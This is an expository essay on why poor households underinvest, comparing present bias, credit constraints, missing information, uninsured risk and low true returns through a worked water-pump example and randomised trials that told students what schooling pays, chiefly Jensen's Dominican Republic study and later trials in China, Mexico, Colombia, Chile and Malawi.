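# Credit constraints, missing information and risk as explanations of human underinvestment, and what they imply for short-horizon AI

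## What is underinvestment, and what could cause it?

Underinvestment means not making an investment whose benefits to the investor, properly valued, exceed its cost. Much of the research on it concerns poor households, such as parents who end a child's schooling early, families who go without a mosquito net or a vaccination, and farmers who plant without fertiliser. *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (Karlan, Osei and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical case in northern Ghana. It cites trials on farmers' own plots in which an extra $60 an acre spent on fertiliser and the labour to spread it brought in $215 of additional crop. Yet the median farmer in the study's comparison group used no chemical inputs.

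One explanation is present bias, which means giving too much weight to the present. But the farmer may be unable to borrow, may not know how profitable fertiliser is, or may be unable to afford the loss if the rains fail. Fertiliser may also be unprofitable on that farmer's land, in which case not using it is not underinvestment.

Poor countries offer high rates of return but do not grow correspondingly fast, which Kremer and Rao (2018), in *Behavioral Development Economics*, call the "Euler equation puzzle." The Euler equation holds when a person has divided spending between this year and next as well as possible. Schilbach (2021), in an MIT lecture also titled *Behavioral Development Economics*, works out what it implies. If one more unit of capital returns 50 percent a year, people value next year at 0.96 of this year, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending (a common assumption),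 their consumption should grow by 44 percent a year, since 0.96 × 1.5 = 1.44. If people care more about keeping their spending steady, the figure falls to 20 percent, which still multiplies consumption by 38 in twenty years. Poor households do not get rich nearly that fast, so something must keep them from using the returns.

### The investment rule

The benchmark is a simple rule. A person should invest if the discounted sum of the expected benefits exceeds the cost:

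δb₁ + δ²b₂ + … + δᵀb_T > p

Here p is the price today, b₁ to b_T are the benefits the person expects in years 1 to T, and δ is the discount factor, the weight on a benefit one year away relative to the same benefit now.

Suppose a water pump costs 100 today and adds 30 a year to a farm's income for ten years, starting one year from now. At δ = 0.9, the first payment is worth 27 today, the second 24.3, and the last 10.5. All ten payments together are worth 175.9, so the farmer gains 75.9 by buying the pump. Its return is about 27 percent a year.

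A farmer with a δ below about 0.785 who had to pay for the pump out of this year's spending would refuse it. This would not be underinvestment, because the benefits, valued at the farmer's own δ, are less than the cost. Schilbach thinks plain impatience of this kind could not explain the puzzle. A person with δ = 0.5 would not give up $1 today for $1 billion in thirty years, and nobody that impatient would own land or get an education, yet poor people do both.

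The rule also rests on several assumptions. *Experimental Insights on the Constraints to Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Bridle, Magruder and colleagues, 2019) repeats the standard claim that farmers adopt whatever is profitable if markets capture all costs and benefits and the farmers are fully informed and unconstrained. Any of these conditions can fail, as can the assumption that people discount at a steady rate.

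### Present bias

The standard model of present bias adds one parameter to ordinary discounting. At time t a person maximises

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

where u_t is utility in period t, meaning satisfaction net of effort and discomfort, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on everything later than now. With β = 1 the model reduces to ordinary discounting. Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to one person's choices over time.

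Because β carries no exponent, the person discounts by βδ between now and next year, but only by δ between next year and the year after. When next year arrives, the extra discount applies between that year and the one after it.

For a farmer with β = 0.5, the pump is worth half of 175.9, or 87.9, so the farmer refuses to pay 100. If the farmer plans to buy the pump next year instead, both the cost and the benefits lie in the future, and β shrinks them equally. That plan is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × (175.9 − 100) = 34.1 today, so the farmer refuses now but intends to buy in a year. A year later the comparison is again 87.9 against 100, and the farmer refuses again. Laibson gives the example of someone who wants to start an aggressive savings plan next year but, when next year comes, wants to put off the sacrifice for another year.

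How long this goes on depends on self-knowledge. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) distinguishes naive people, who expect to have no present bias in future, from sophisticated people, who predict it correctly. A naive farmer expects to buy next year and sees no need for help, while a sophisticated one may look for a commitment device, which restricts or penalises one's own later choices. A contract to buy the pump next year would work if the penalty for backing out exceeded 12.1, the amount by which the farmer will then prefer not to buy. Even sophisticated people may turn such contracts down, because a binding promise makes it harder to adapt if circumstances change.

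A β of 0.5 is a strong bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang pooled 86 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* and estimated an average β of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards, such as consumption or relief from effort. The farmer buys the pump at any β above 0.57, so present bias of average strength would not prevent the purchase, but it could easily prevent a less profitable one. A pump that added 20 a year would be worth 117.2 to an unbiased buyer and 87.9 to one with β = 0.75. Present bias alone therefore better explains why people pass up good investments than why they pass up extremely profitable ones.

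The model discounts utility rather than money. Ericson and Laibson trace the distinction to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that anyone who can borrow and lend at a given interest rate must discount money at that rate, however impatient they are about enjoyment. A present-biased farmer with easy credit could borrow the full price of the pump, repay the loan from the pump's earnings and give up nothing today. Present bias stops the purchase only if buying the pump requires a sacrifice now, either of effort or of money needed for this month's food.

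Ericson and Laibson also prefer the broader term "present-focused preferences", because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. The word "underinvestment" calls for the same caution. Saying that the farmer with β = 0.5 underinvests means judging the farmer's choices by the plan made for next year rather than by the later decision to break it.

### Too little cash and no loan

A farmer with 80 in cash and no access to a loan cannot buy a pump that costs 100, even if the farmer is patient and well informed. This is the simplest kind of credit constraint, a limit on how much a person can borrow. A very high interest rate can also be a credit constraint. *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies* (Berkouwer and Dean, 2022) reports that Kenya's largest mobile lender charged a fee of 7.5 percent on loans due within a month. Compounded monthly, a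 debt at that rate grows by 138 percent in a year, and a pump that returns 27 percent would not cover the interest.

Lenders have reasons to limit credit. Bridle and colleagues describe how, when lenders raise interest rates to cover the risk of default, they can drive away careful borrowers and attract people who do not intend to repay, which increases defaults further. Joint liability, under which a group of neighbours is responsible for each member's loan, works poorly for farmers because a single flood or pest can ruin the whole group.

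Having 100 in cash may not be enough either, because the farmer also has to eat. To capture this, Berkouwer and Dean, who developed their framework for an experiment with efficient cookstoves in Nairobi, compare utilities in place of sums of money. Their condition defines the highest price p* that a person would pay:

u(c₀) − u(c₀ − p* + l) = Σ D(t) [u(c_t + ψ_t − r_t) − u(c_t)], summed over t = 1 to T

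The left side is the sacrifice today. c₀ is what the person would consume today without the purchase, l is the loan, and u converts consumption into utility. The right side is the later gain. In year t, the purchase changes the person's consumption from c_t to c_t plus the benefit ψ_t minus the loan repayment r_t. D(t) is the weight on year t, which is δᵗ for a person without present bias and βδᵗ for a person with it. T is the number of years the investment lasts. A person should buy at any price below p*. A credit constraint makes l smaller and reduces the repayments correspondingly.

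Suppose the farmer consumes 120 a year and u is logarithmic, so each extra unit matters more to someone who has little. Without a loan, buying the pump cuts this year's consumption from 120 to 20, and ten years at 150 don't make up for that. The farmer refuses because p* is about 88, below the pump's price of 100, even though the benefits are worth 175.9 in money, δ is 0.9, there is no present bias and every belief is correct. With a loan of 100 at 10 percent interest, repaid at 16.3 a year for ten years, willingness to pay rises to about 156 and the farmer buys.

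### A low perceived return

The benefits in the investment rule are the ones the decision-maker expects. A farmer who believes the pump adds 10 a year values it at 58.6 and refuses to buy it. Accurate information would change that decision, but a loan at an ordinary rate would not, because the repayments of 16.3 a year would exceed the income the farmer expects.

Berkouwer and Dean multiply the benefits by a factor θ below 1, so the person perceives θψ_t instead of ψ_t. They use θ to represent inattention, where a buyer could work out the savings but does not think about them. It can represent ignorance equally well. The farmer who expects 10 a year when the true benefit is 30 has θ = 1/3.

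In the investment rule, β and θ both scale down every future benefit. A farmer with β = 0.5 and correct beliefs values the pump at 87.9, and so does an unbiased farmer who believes it pays 15 a year. An observer who sees only that they refuse to buy the pump today cannot tell them apart. But the present-biased farmer intends to buy it next year, while the misinformed farmer does not, because buying then also looks like a loss.

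### Uninsured risk

The pump may also be risky. Suppose there is an even chance of water under the field, and the pump brings 60 a year if there is water and nothing if there isn't. The average return is still 30 a year, and the average value is still 175.9. A farmer who takes the ten-year loan will have 163.7 a year to live on if there is water and 103.7 if there isn't. With logarithmic utility, the pump is still worth buying. But if the family needs 110 a year to survive, the farmer cannot risk buying it.

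An insurer could remove this risk by collecting 30 a year from farmers who strike water and paying 30 a year to those who do not. It would break even on average, and each farmer would end up with a certain 30 a year. Where nobody offers such a contract, the risk is uninsured and the farmer's refusal to buy is sensible. The refusal still counts as underinvestment in the sense that matters for policy, because a feasible arrangement would make the purchase worthwhile.

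Schilbach questions how much underinvestment risk alone can explain. Patient people who face large shocks should build up enough savings that one bad season hardly alters what a family can consume over a lifetime. Risk should then discourage investment only modestly. In fact, poor households often have small savings buffers, and their consumption falls when their income falls. This makes risk a serious obstacle to investment, but it doesn't explain why the buffers are small. Present bias is one possible explanation.

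### When refusing is right

The remaining possibility is that the true return is low. Researchers usually estimate returns as averages, often from people who chose to invest, and the people who did not may differ from them. Suri's *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* makes this argument about hybrid maize, which many farmers do not plant even though it raises average farm profits dramatically. Benefits and costs vary from farm to farm. Suri estimates that the farmers with the highest gross returns did not use hybrid seed, and that poor infrastructure made it costly for them to obtain. In the pump example, a farmer who has to spend another 80 on transport would pay 180 for benefits of 175.9, and is right to refuse.

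Returns can also fall short of expectations everywhere at once. Berkouwer and Dean's comparison of published estimates includes US home energy-efficiency investments with zero or negative annual returns.

A low return can be mistaken for impatience. If the pump has a 15 percent chance each year of breaking down for good, a farmer with δ = 0.9 should value it at only about 91. Ericson and Laibson describe a subtler case, in which people do not know how large the yearly risk is. The longer a promised benefit survives, the more likely it is that the risk was small all along, so a sensible person discounts the near future steeply and the distant future gently. This looks like present bias, but the person has no self-control problem and would not benefit from a commitment device.

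### Removing one obstacle at a time

Because a person's refusal to invest can have many explanations, economists run randomised trials. They divide similar people into groups by lottery and give one group something that removes a single obstacle, such as a loan or a leaflet on returns. The lottery makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including wealth and patience. If the treated group invests more, the obstacle was holding back at least some of its members. The result is an average, so it does not identify which members were held back.

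Researchers can learn more from trials that cross two treatments. In northern Ghana, Karlan and colleagues gave some maize farmers cash, some free rainfall insurance, some both and some neither. In their model, if farmers lack only credit, cash should raise risky investments such as fertiliser, while free insurance should lower them, because insured farmers expect to be better off later and want to spend more now. If farmers lack only insurance, the insurance should raise investment and the cash should do little. If both markets work, neither gift should affect investment. If both are missing, the simple model predicts that farmers will respond as if credit were the only problem, although Karlan and colleagues note that in a more general model insurance could raise or lower investment.

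Applied to the pump, the same reasoning gives each farmer a remedy.

| Farmer | Information | Loan | Insurance | Commitment device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.5) | No | Often, because it postpones the cost | No | Yes, if the farmer foresees the reversal |
| Has 80 in cash and cannot borrow | No | Yes | No | No |
| Believes the pump pays 10 a year | Yes | No | No | No |
| Faces 60 a year or nothing | No | Little | Yes | No |
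| Would truly gain too little | No | No | No | No |

The loan column is the least clear-cut, since a present-biased farmer and one who is merely short of cash may both accept.

One person can belong in several rows. Present-biased people tend to spend whatever cash they have, so their shortage of money may be a result of present bias. Schilbach raises this possibility, as do Berkouwer and Dean. Missing information can also create risk. Magruder (2018), in *An Assessment of Experimental Evidence on Agricultural Technology Adoption in Developing Countries*, suggests that farmers who do not know a technology well face an additional risk that no insurance policy covers, and that this weakens their demand for both credit and insurance.

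When a farmer faces two obstacles, a trial that removes only one can also fail to detect either. Suppose a farmer has 80 in cash and believes that the pump pays 10 a year. A loan alone will not lead the farmer to buy, because the pump still looks like a bad purchase, and neither will information alone, because the farmer still cannot afford it. Separate trials of the loan and the information would show no effect, and researchers might wrongly reject both explanations. This farmer would buy only with both, so a trial would have to give some farmers the loan and the information together to detect the effect.

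## What happened when students in the Dominican Republic were told what schooling pays?

Around 2001, 80 to 90 percent of young people in the Dominican Republic finished primary school, but only 25 to 30 percent finished secondary school. Men with a secondary education earned about 40 percent more than men who had stopped after primary school. A boy who leaves school at 14 therefore seems to pass up a profitable investment, like the farmer who refuses a pump. Jensen, in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), tested whether such boys knew how much more they could earn by finishing secondary school.

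Economists had rarely asked young people what they expected to gain from schooling. Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, objected that studies assumed these expectations instead. Pupils act on the return they perceive, so an economist who assumes the wrong beliefs will misread their choices. Suppose schooling pays more for abler pupils, but all pupils expect the same average gain. Abler pupils will then enrol no more often than others. An economist who assumes that they know their own prospects will wrongly conclude that they do not care about income, because a higher payoff does not make them more likely to enrol. An economist can also mistake pupils' ignorance of the return for impatience.

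Manski concluded that researchers cannot separate the effects of preferences, expectations and opportunities by looking only at people's choices, and that they should ask people what they expect. Many economists distrusted such answers because respondents have no incentive to think carefully. Eric Hanushek, who commented on the paper, agreed that expectations matter but doubted that surveying them would produce useful results soon.

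### What the boys expected

Jensen first had to measure the return to schooling, because nobody had published an estimate for the country. A household survey in January 2001 covered its thirty largest cities and towns. Men aged 30 to 40 with only a primary education earned an average of 3,180 pesos a month, and those who had finished secondary school and gone no further earned 4,479. The difference was 1,299 pesos, then worth about $78.

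That spring, interviewers questioned 2,250 boys in eighth grade, the last compulsory year, choosing 15 at random for each of 150 neighbourhoods in the household survey. Each boy estimated what he would earn at age 30 to 40 if he stopped school now, after secondary school or after university. He also estimated what men of that age across the country currently earned at each level of education. The second set of questions helps because a boy may know things about his own prospects that researchers don't. If he attends a bad school, he may be right to expect low earnings for himself, but that gives him no reason to underestimate what other men earn.

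On average, the boys expected to earn 3,516 pesos without secondary school and 3,845 with it. This gap of 329 pesos is a quarter of the one the survey measured. About 42 percent of the boys expected no gap at all, and 12 percent expected a larger gap than the measured one. The boys put the gap for other men even lower, at 287 pesos, so private knowledge of their own prospects does not explain their pessimism.

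Given these beliefs, leaving school made sense. Jensen calculated that, even if school were free, a boy who expected to work until 65 and discounted the future at 5 percent a year (a δ of about 0.95) would value his lifetime earnings 11 percent more highly without secondary school. Unless school brought benefits other than wages, staying would be worthwhile only if he discounted the future at 0.5 percent a year or less (a δ of at least 0.995).

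By a rough calculation, four years of school cost the boy 48 months of pay at 3,516 pesos, or about 169,000 pesos. An extra 329 pesos a month from age 18 to 65 would total about 186,000. The gain barely exceeds the cost even before discounting, so impatience isn't needed to explain low enrolment. This calculation overstates the lost pay, since few 14-year-olds earn a grown man's wage. If boys could earn only half as much during those four years, school would pay at discount rates up to about 3.5 percent, but still not at the 5 percent Jensen assumed.

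### Were the boys wrong?

The measured return is a simple difference between averages, and men who finish secondary school may differ from other men in ability or family background. When Jensen adjusted for other characteristics, the return fell by about five percentage points. An estimate based on how far people had lived from a school as children was 10 to 20 percent higher. World Bank figures for 2000 to 2006 put the return lower, at 20 to 30 percent, or roughly 640 to 950 pesos a month, which is still two to three times what the boys expected.

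A correct average can also mislead the person who hears it. As with hybrid maize, those who do not invest may have less to gain than those who do. The return may also change by the time a boy is old enough to earn it. The boys in the trial turned 30 around 2017, and *Educational Upgrading and Returns to Skills in Latin America* (2011) reports that returns to finishing secondary school fell across the region between 1990 and 2010. But the boys also underestimated what educated men were already earning, so a forecast of falling returns cannot fully explain their low estimates.

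The survey questions were crude. They did not define "expect" or ask how uncertain the boys were, and about 10 percent gave no usable answer. Jensen had simplified a method from *Eliciting Student Expectations of the Returns to Schooling* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994), which asked American high-school and college students for the probabilities of different earnings. *Education choices and returns to schooling* (Attanasio and Kaufmann, 2014) used a Mexican survey whose questions fell between these two in detail. Interviewers explained probability with a ruler marked from 0 to 100, then asked for the least and the most a young person could earn at 25 and the chance of earning more than the midpoint (4,000 pesos for someone who answered 2,000 and 6,000). Researchers can calculate both expected earnings and perceived risk from these three numbers if they assume a shape for the distribution. *Measuring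 subjective expectations in developing countries* (Delavande, Gine and McKenzie, 2011) found that people in poor countries can generally answer such questions and that their answers help predict what they do.

Survey wording also matters, because a question about wages alone can miss mistaken beliefs about employment. Berry and Coffman (2012) surveyed people who knew fairly accurately how wages rise with schooling among those who have work, but who greatly underestimated the chance of having work, especially for the highly educated. This problem does not explain the Dominican result, because the measured gap hardly changes when men without earnings are left out.

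Jensen suggests that the boys were misled by where they lived. More than 70 percent of them had learned about earnings mainly from people in their own community. If half of all secondary graduates earn 3,500 pesos, and the other half earn 5,500 and move to richer neighbourhoods, a boy in a poor neighbourhood meets only graduates who earn 3,500, hardly more than the men around him who left after primary school. Economists call this a selection problem, and Manski had predicted that young people would face it as researchers do. Jensen found some support for this explanation but could not rule out others.

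### What the information changed

At the end of the interview, boys in a randomly chosen half of the schools heard the results of the household survey. The interviewer read out average earnings of about 3,200 pesos for men with primary education and 4,500 for men with secondary education, pointed out the 41 percent difference, and repeated the figures. Boys could ask questions, and interviewers told them that the figures were averages, not forecasts of what any one boy would earn. Jensen randomised whole schools rather than individual boys because classmates would have passed the information on.

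The interviewers asked about expected earnings again in October, four to six months later.

| Monthly earnings at age 30 to 40, in pesos | Without secondary school | With secondary school | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the household survey | 3,180 | 4,479 | 1,299 |
| Expected by all boys in spring | 3,516 | 3,845 | 329 |
| Expected by uninformed boys in October | 3,583 | 4,001 | 418 |
| Expected by informed boys in October | 3,230 | 3,995 | 765 |

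The informed boys raised their perceived return to secondary school by about 367 pesos relative to the uninformed boys. Most of the increase came from a 284-peso fall in what they expected to earn without secondary school, while what they expected to earn with it rose by only 82 pesos. Their expectations for primary education ended up close to the 3,200 pesos they had been told men with that schooling earn, but they still expected about 500 pesos less than the 4,500 they had been quoted for secondary graduates.

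Even very impatient boys had a reason to respond to the information, so the fact that some stayed in school does not show that they were patient. A boy who now thinks that leaving school pays 284 pesos a month less than he had believed also thinks that he gives up less by staying, starting immediately. By the rough calculation, this immediate saving makes up about a sixth of the total change in the value of school for a boy who discounts at 5 percent a year, and well over half for one who discounts at 30 percent. This argument assumes that the boys revised their estimates of what they could earn as teenagers, but the survey asked only about earnings at ages 30 to 40.

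### Did they stay in school?

Of the boys who were told what schooling pays, 59 percent returned to school the next year, compared with 55 percent of those who weren't told. If the information had no effect, a difference that size would arise by chance about 8 or 9 times in 100. Jensen followed the boys until 2005, and for up to two more years if they were still enrolled. Over the first four years, the informed boys completed an average of 0.20 more years of school, a statistically significant difference. The share who finished secondary school rose only from 30 to 32 percent, which could easily be chance.

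Researchers checked the boys' accounts of their schooling with the schools and found little sign of exaggeration. They could confirm 91 percent of the final records, and only 27 boys had reported something different from their school. The interview itself also seemed to have no effect, since boys who were interviewed but not told what schooling pays returned to school at about the same rate as boys at thirty other schools where nobody was interviewed.

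It is less certain that the boys stayed on because their beliefs changed. The interviewers may also have encouraged them, or made them more confident in what they already believed. Jensen tested this by looking only at boys whose perceived return had risen by less than 1,000 pesos, and described the effects among them as extremely small. But the estimated effect on schooling was 0.13 years, well over half of the effect in the full sample, and was not statistically distinguishable from either zero or the full effect. The test is therefore only weak evidence that changed beliefs kept the boys in school.

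Beliefs also explain little of who stays in school. Among the uninformed boys, perceived returns accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in schooling, perhaps partly because the questions measured beliefs poorly. But Jensen estimated that a perceived return 1,000 pesos higher, about enough to close the gap with the measured return, was associated with an increase of nine percentage points in the share finishing secondary school. About 70 percent of boys did not finish, so most would still have left early even with accurate beliefs.

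The trial left out girls because, in preliminary discussions, most would not estimate their earnings, thinking they would never work. It left out rural areas, where about a third of the population lived, because farm incomes were too hard to measure. Rural children may know even less about what schooling pays, since they meet fewer educated adults, so information could help them more. For girls, it may also matter who receives the information. Attanasio and Kaufmann found that mothers' expectations strongly predicted whether Mexican girls went on to high school or college, while the girls' own expectations did not. A later Dominican programme showed videos about the benefits of education to boys and girls in towns and villages. J-PAL LAC's *Learning the Value of Education in the Dominican Republic* reports preliminary results in which dropout fell by 2.5 to 3 percentage points, but only after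 a year.

### Why only the better-off boys responded

Jensen then divided the boys at the median household income per person. Even the better-off half were fairly poor.

| Effect of the information | All boys | Poorer half | Better-off half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived return, pesos a month | +367 | +344 | +386 |
| Returned to school next year, percentage points | +4.1 | +0.6 | +7.2 |
| Finished secondary school, percentage points | +2.3 | −1.0 | +5.4 |
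| Years of schooling | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.33 |

The poorer and better-off boys raised their estimates of what schooling pays by about the same amount, but only the better-off boys got noticeably more schooling. We would expect this if the poorer boys faced two obstacles, like the farmer who has 80 in cash and also thinks the pump pays only 10 a year. A family that depends on a son's wages or cannot pay for school may have to take him out, whatever he believes about his future earnings. If the family could borrow against those earnings, it could keep him in school. The credit constraint affects his schooling only once he thinks school is a good investment and wants to stay.

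The interest rate also matters. Using the informed boys' average beliefs, the rough calculation gives a return on secondary school of about 5 percent a year, or 10 percent if boys earn half an adult's wage. A family that could borrow only at a moneylender's higher rate would still be right not to borrow for school.

Jensen advises caution about this comparison because the trial was not stratified by income. In a stratified trial, researchers draw lots separately among poorer and richer families, so that each half has similar numbers of informed and uninformed boys. Jensen could not do this because the first interviews took place at school, before anyone had measured family income. The informed and uninformed boys within each half were nevertheless similar in the characteristics the survey recorded. The difference in effect between the two halves was statistically significant for years of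 schooling, but not for returning to school or finishing it.

Another problem is that the researchers measured income in October, when many boys had already left school. If a boy's wages counted towards his family's income, leaving school could have moved the family from the poorer half to the better-off half.

The poorer boys had also expected a smaller gap before the trial, 231 pesos against 417 for the better-off boys. Adding the estimated effects raises these to about 575 and 803 pesos. A similar increase may therefore have convinced many better-off boys that school was worthwhile while leaving many poorer boys unconvinced, even if credit constraints played no role. Jensen replies that perceived returns predicted schooling less well among the poor, as earlier work in Mexico had also found. But the Dominican difference was not statistically significant, so it does not settle the question.

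The trial did not assign poverty at random. Poorer boys may have attended worse schools, lived farther from a secondary school or been more impatient, and any of these could have weakened their response. Credit constraints are also a plausible explanation, but the trial did not test them directly, since no family received a loan or a grant.

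## Why has information on returns worked in some places and not in others?

Mexico's education ministry soon designed its own version of Jensen's experiment, and researchers tried similar messages in Africa, China and South America. Few of these trials kept more pupils in school, though some changed what pupils studied or their test scores.

Loyalka, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Can information and counseling help students from poor rural areas*, trained teachers in poor Chinese counties to give seventh-graders a lesson on wages and school costs. In the Mexican trial, which de Hoyos and Avitabile describe in *Can information on the economic returns to schooling motivate students*, tenth-graders learned what people earn with and without an upper secondary diploma. Bonilla, Bottan and Ham (2017), in *Information Policies and Higher Education Choices*, sent young graduates into public high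 schools in Bogotá to talk about graduate pay, student loans and the exam colleges use for admission. Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman (2015), in *The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions*, worked with Chile's government to show loan applicants what past graduates of each degree earned. Dizon-Ross (2019), in *Parents' Beliefs about Their Children's Academic Ability*, told parents in Malawi how their children were doing at school.

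| Country | Sample | Message | Beliefs afterwards | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12,786 seventh-graders in 131 schools | 45-minute lesson on pay and costs at each level | Not reported | No significant change in dropout, maths scores or plans |
| Mexico | Tenth-graders in 54 technical high schools | Average pay with and without the diploma | Closer to actual pay | Same graduation rate, higher maths scores |
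| Colombia | 6,601 final-year pupils in 115 schools | 35-minute talk | Unchanged | Same college enrolment, slightly more entry to top colleges |
| Chile | 49,166 loan applicants | Pay and loan costs for each degree, shown online | Inferred from choices | Same college enrolment, fewer students in low-paying degrees |
| Malawi | Parents of primary pupils | Each child's own test results | Closer to actual results | More enrolment of strong pupils, less of weak ones |

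The messages also reached people at different points in their schooling. Jensen's interviewers spoke to Dominican boys a few months before they had to decide whether to stay in school. The Chinese pupils were 13 or 14 and more than two years away from high school, and the researchers measured the results only five months after the lesson. The Mexican pupils had already entered upper secondary school. The Chileans had applied for student loans, so most of them presumably already meant to go to college. The lack of an effect on enrolment in Chile is therefore weak evidence about young people who never apply.

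### Students who already expected too much

Telling people what schooling pays should keep them in school only if they underestimate it. The students in Bogotá overestimated graduates' earnings, by 95 percent for four-year degrees and 64 percent for two-year vocational degrees. If they had believed the talk, college would have looked less attractive.

Some of this optimism may come from the survey. Students picked an answer between one and "10 or more" times the minimum wage, and vocational graduates earned 2.0 times the minimum, so the scale left far more room to guess too high than too low. But the scale doesn't explain why the talk failed to change students' answers. Bonilla and colleagues calculate that their trial could have detected a change of 12 percentage points in the 95 percent error, and they found no change close to that size five months later.

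The talk did raise the share of students who knew of the national loan programme, by at least 4.6 percentage points from almost 70 percent. About 44 percent of students went on to college, and the talk didn't change that figure. It did seem to raise entry to the country's ten best colleges by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Only 1.1 percent of students went to one, so the relative increase is about half, but that means only about one more student in every 180. After Bonilla and colleagues adjusted for testing several outcomes, the result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

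In China, too, pupils may not have been pessimistic about wages. At the median, they expected 1,000 yuan a month after junior high school, 1,500 after vocational high school and 2,000 after academic high school. A pupil with these beliefs would expect academic high school to double their pay. But the median pupil overestimated the cost of vocational school, guessing 5,000 yuan a year when the true net cost was about 3,000. The lesson covered costs as well as wages, yet plans to attend vocational school did not increase.

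### Messages that did not sink in

The way information is delivered may matter as much as its content. Jensen's interviewers spoke to each boy separately, while the Chinese and Colombian pupils heard the figures in class along with much other material. The Chinese pupils said they liked the lesson, and 88 percent wrote on feedback forms that it would make them study harder and stay in school, but dropout did not fall.

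Peru's government provided information on returns in two formats, a video series and an app. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Information Provision on Human Capital Accumulation and Child Labor*, the videos raised the return that urban students expected from university by 8 percent but had no significant effect on expectations in rural areas. The app raised the expectations of both students and parents. Dropout also appeared to fall.

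Who delivers the information may also matter. In Madagascar, Nguyen compared giving families statistics with introducing them to role models. Loyalka and colleagues cite higher test scores among pupils who received information on returns. Bonilla and colleagues chose recent graduates as speakers because they read Nguyen's results as favouring role models over researchers, but a credible speaker was not enough to change their students' beliefs.

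People can learn from such figures. In *How Do College Students Respond to Public Information about Earnings?*, Wiswall and Zafar (2015) gave American college students accurate figures on what people earn. The students had been badly misinformed, and they revised their beliefs in a sensible direction. The size of the revision depended on how specific and informative the figures were.

### Better beliefs without more graduates

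The Mexican trial is a harder case for the theory. The students did underestimate graduates' pay, boys by 25 percent and girls by 35 percent. Almost three years later, students who had heard the figures gave more accurate estimates than those who had not, but they were no more likely to finish high school.

The ministry also gave students a very favourable account of the diploma. It told them that a man with an upper secondary diploma earned 1,634 pesos a month more than a man without one, or 784,320 pesos more over a working life. The second figure is the first multiplied by 480 months. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, forty years of that gain are worth only about 336,000 pesos at the start of working life, before subtracting any pay lost while studying. Even so, the message did not raise the graduation rate.

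Students did change in other ways. Girls reported working harder, and their maths scores rose by 0.34 standard deviations, a large effect for a few sentences of information. Some girls moved from biology-related courses to economics courses with more maths. Boys revised their beliefs but not their effort. De Hoyos and Avitabile see some evidence that girls valued the future benefits more, which would mean that patience affected how students used the information, as the investment rule predicts.

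Maths scores also rose more among better-off students. Poorer students reported working harder too, but it did not raise their scores. De Hoyos and Avitabile suggest that only students with advantages such as educated parents could turn extra effort into higher scores. If a poor student wants the diploma but still fails the course, neither information nor a loan removes that obstacle.

Loyalka and colleagues think that a lack of money held back the Chinese pupils. Among those who planned to go straight to work or had no plan, about 40 percent blamed financial difficulties. But if money were the main obstacle, the lesson should have helped pupils from better-off families, as it did in the Dominican Republic. Among the better-off two-thirds of the sample, dropout was 0.8 percentage points higher with the lesson than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result doesn't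 support the credit explanation, but the test is weak because nearly all of these families lived in poor counties.

Bad schools could also explain the result. Pupils' maths scores rose by only 0.02 standard deviations on average during seventh grade. A pupil who has learned almost nothing in a year has reason to doubt that more schooling raises pay.

### When the average is wrong for the person who hears it

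A serious objection to the whole approach is that all the messages about pay gave averages, so the students who ignored them may have been right to do so.

As in the Dominican Republic, graduates may have been more able to begin with. The blog Aid Thoughts made this complaint in *The tricky ethics of education information, J-Pal edition*, saying that the Madagascar trial had shown families how education and income were correlated, not how much education raises income. Pupils who leave early may also have less to gain from staying in school than those who finish.

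Suppose everyone who leaves school early earns 3,000 pesos a month. With a secondary education, half of all pupils would earn 4,800 and the other half 3,300. If only the first half finish school, a survey will show that graduates earn 60 percent more. That figure is correct for those who finished, but a pupil in the other half would gain only 300 pesos a month. This is slightly less than the 329 pesos that Dominican boys expected before the trial, and at that gain leaving school was usually the better choice. If this pupil also expected to gain about 300 pesos, telling him about the 60 percent would make his estimate less accurate.

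The return a pupil can expect also depends on the chance of finishing. If that chance is even, and half a course is worth nothing, the expected gain is half the figure in the message. Many Chinese pupils seem to have overlooked the risk of failing. At the start of seventh grade, 52 percent planned to attend academic high school, although only about a third of pupils from such areas would get there. A separate group received four career counselling lessons, including the one on wages and one on how to get into high school. Counselling raised dropout by 1.7 percentage points, from about 7 percent. Loyalka and colleagues suggest that some pupils learned how hard the entrance requirements were and decided to start work, especially as wages for unskilled labour were rising.

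The lesson on wages alone may have had a similar effect on weak pupils. Among the third of pupils with the lowest maths scores, it raised dropout by about three percentage points, although this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. A newer trial in rural China is consistent with this. Peng, Li and Ye (2026), in *Information and Preference Updates in High-Stakes Academic Choices*, gave 2,714 high school students information on admission chances, the relative difficulty of subjects or pay. Information on difficulty had the largest effect, raising the share who switched track by 6.1 percentage points from a base of roughly 8 percent. Most of those who switched moved away from difficult science and technology subjects.

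Experiments that change who goes to school and then follow those people into work can test whether people on the margin really gain less. GiveWell's *Education in Developing Countries* (2018), a review by an organisation that looks for cost-effective charities, found only two such experiments for secondary schooling. In Ghana, researchers gave scholarships by lottery to students who had won a place but not taken it up. Eight years later, lottery winners on vocational courses earned 24 percent more than losers on such courses, though this result was significant only at the 10 percent level. It was too early to tell for those on academic courses. In Colombia, vouchers for private schools raised formal-sector earnings by 17 percent among applicants to vocational schools but did not raise them among applicants to academic schools.

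These results are evidence against the idea that everyone who stays out of school would gain nothing from it, and they show that the return depends on the course. But the Ghanaian students had wanted to go, so their returns may be higher than those of students who stay out because they doubt that school will pay. GiveWell considered the evidence on earnings too limited to support general conclusions.

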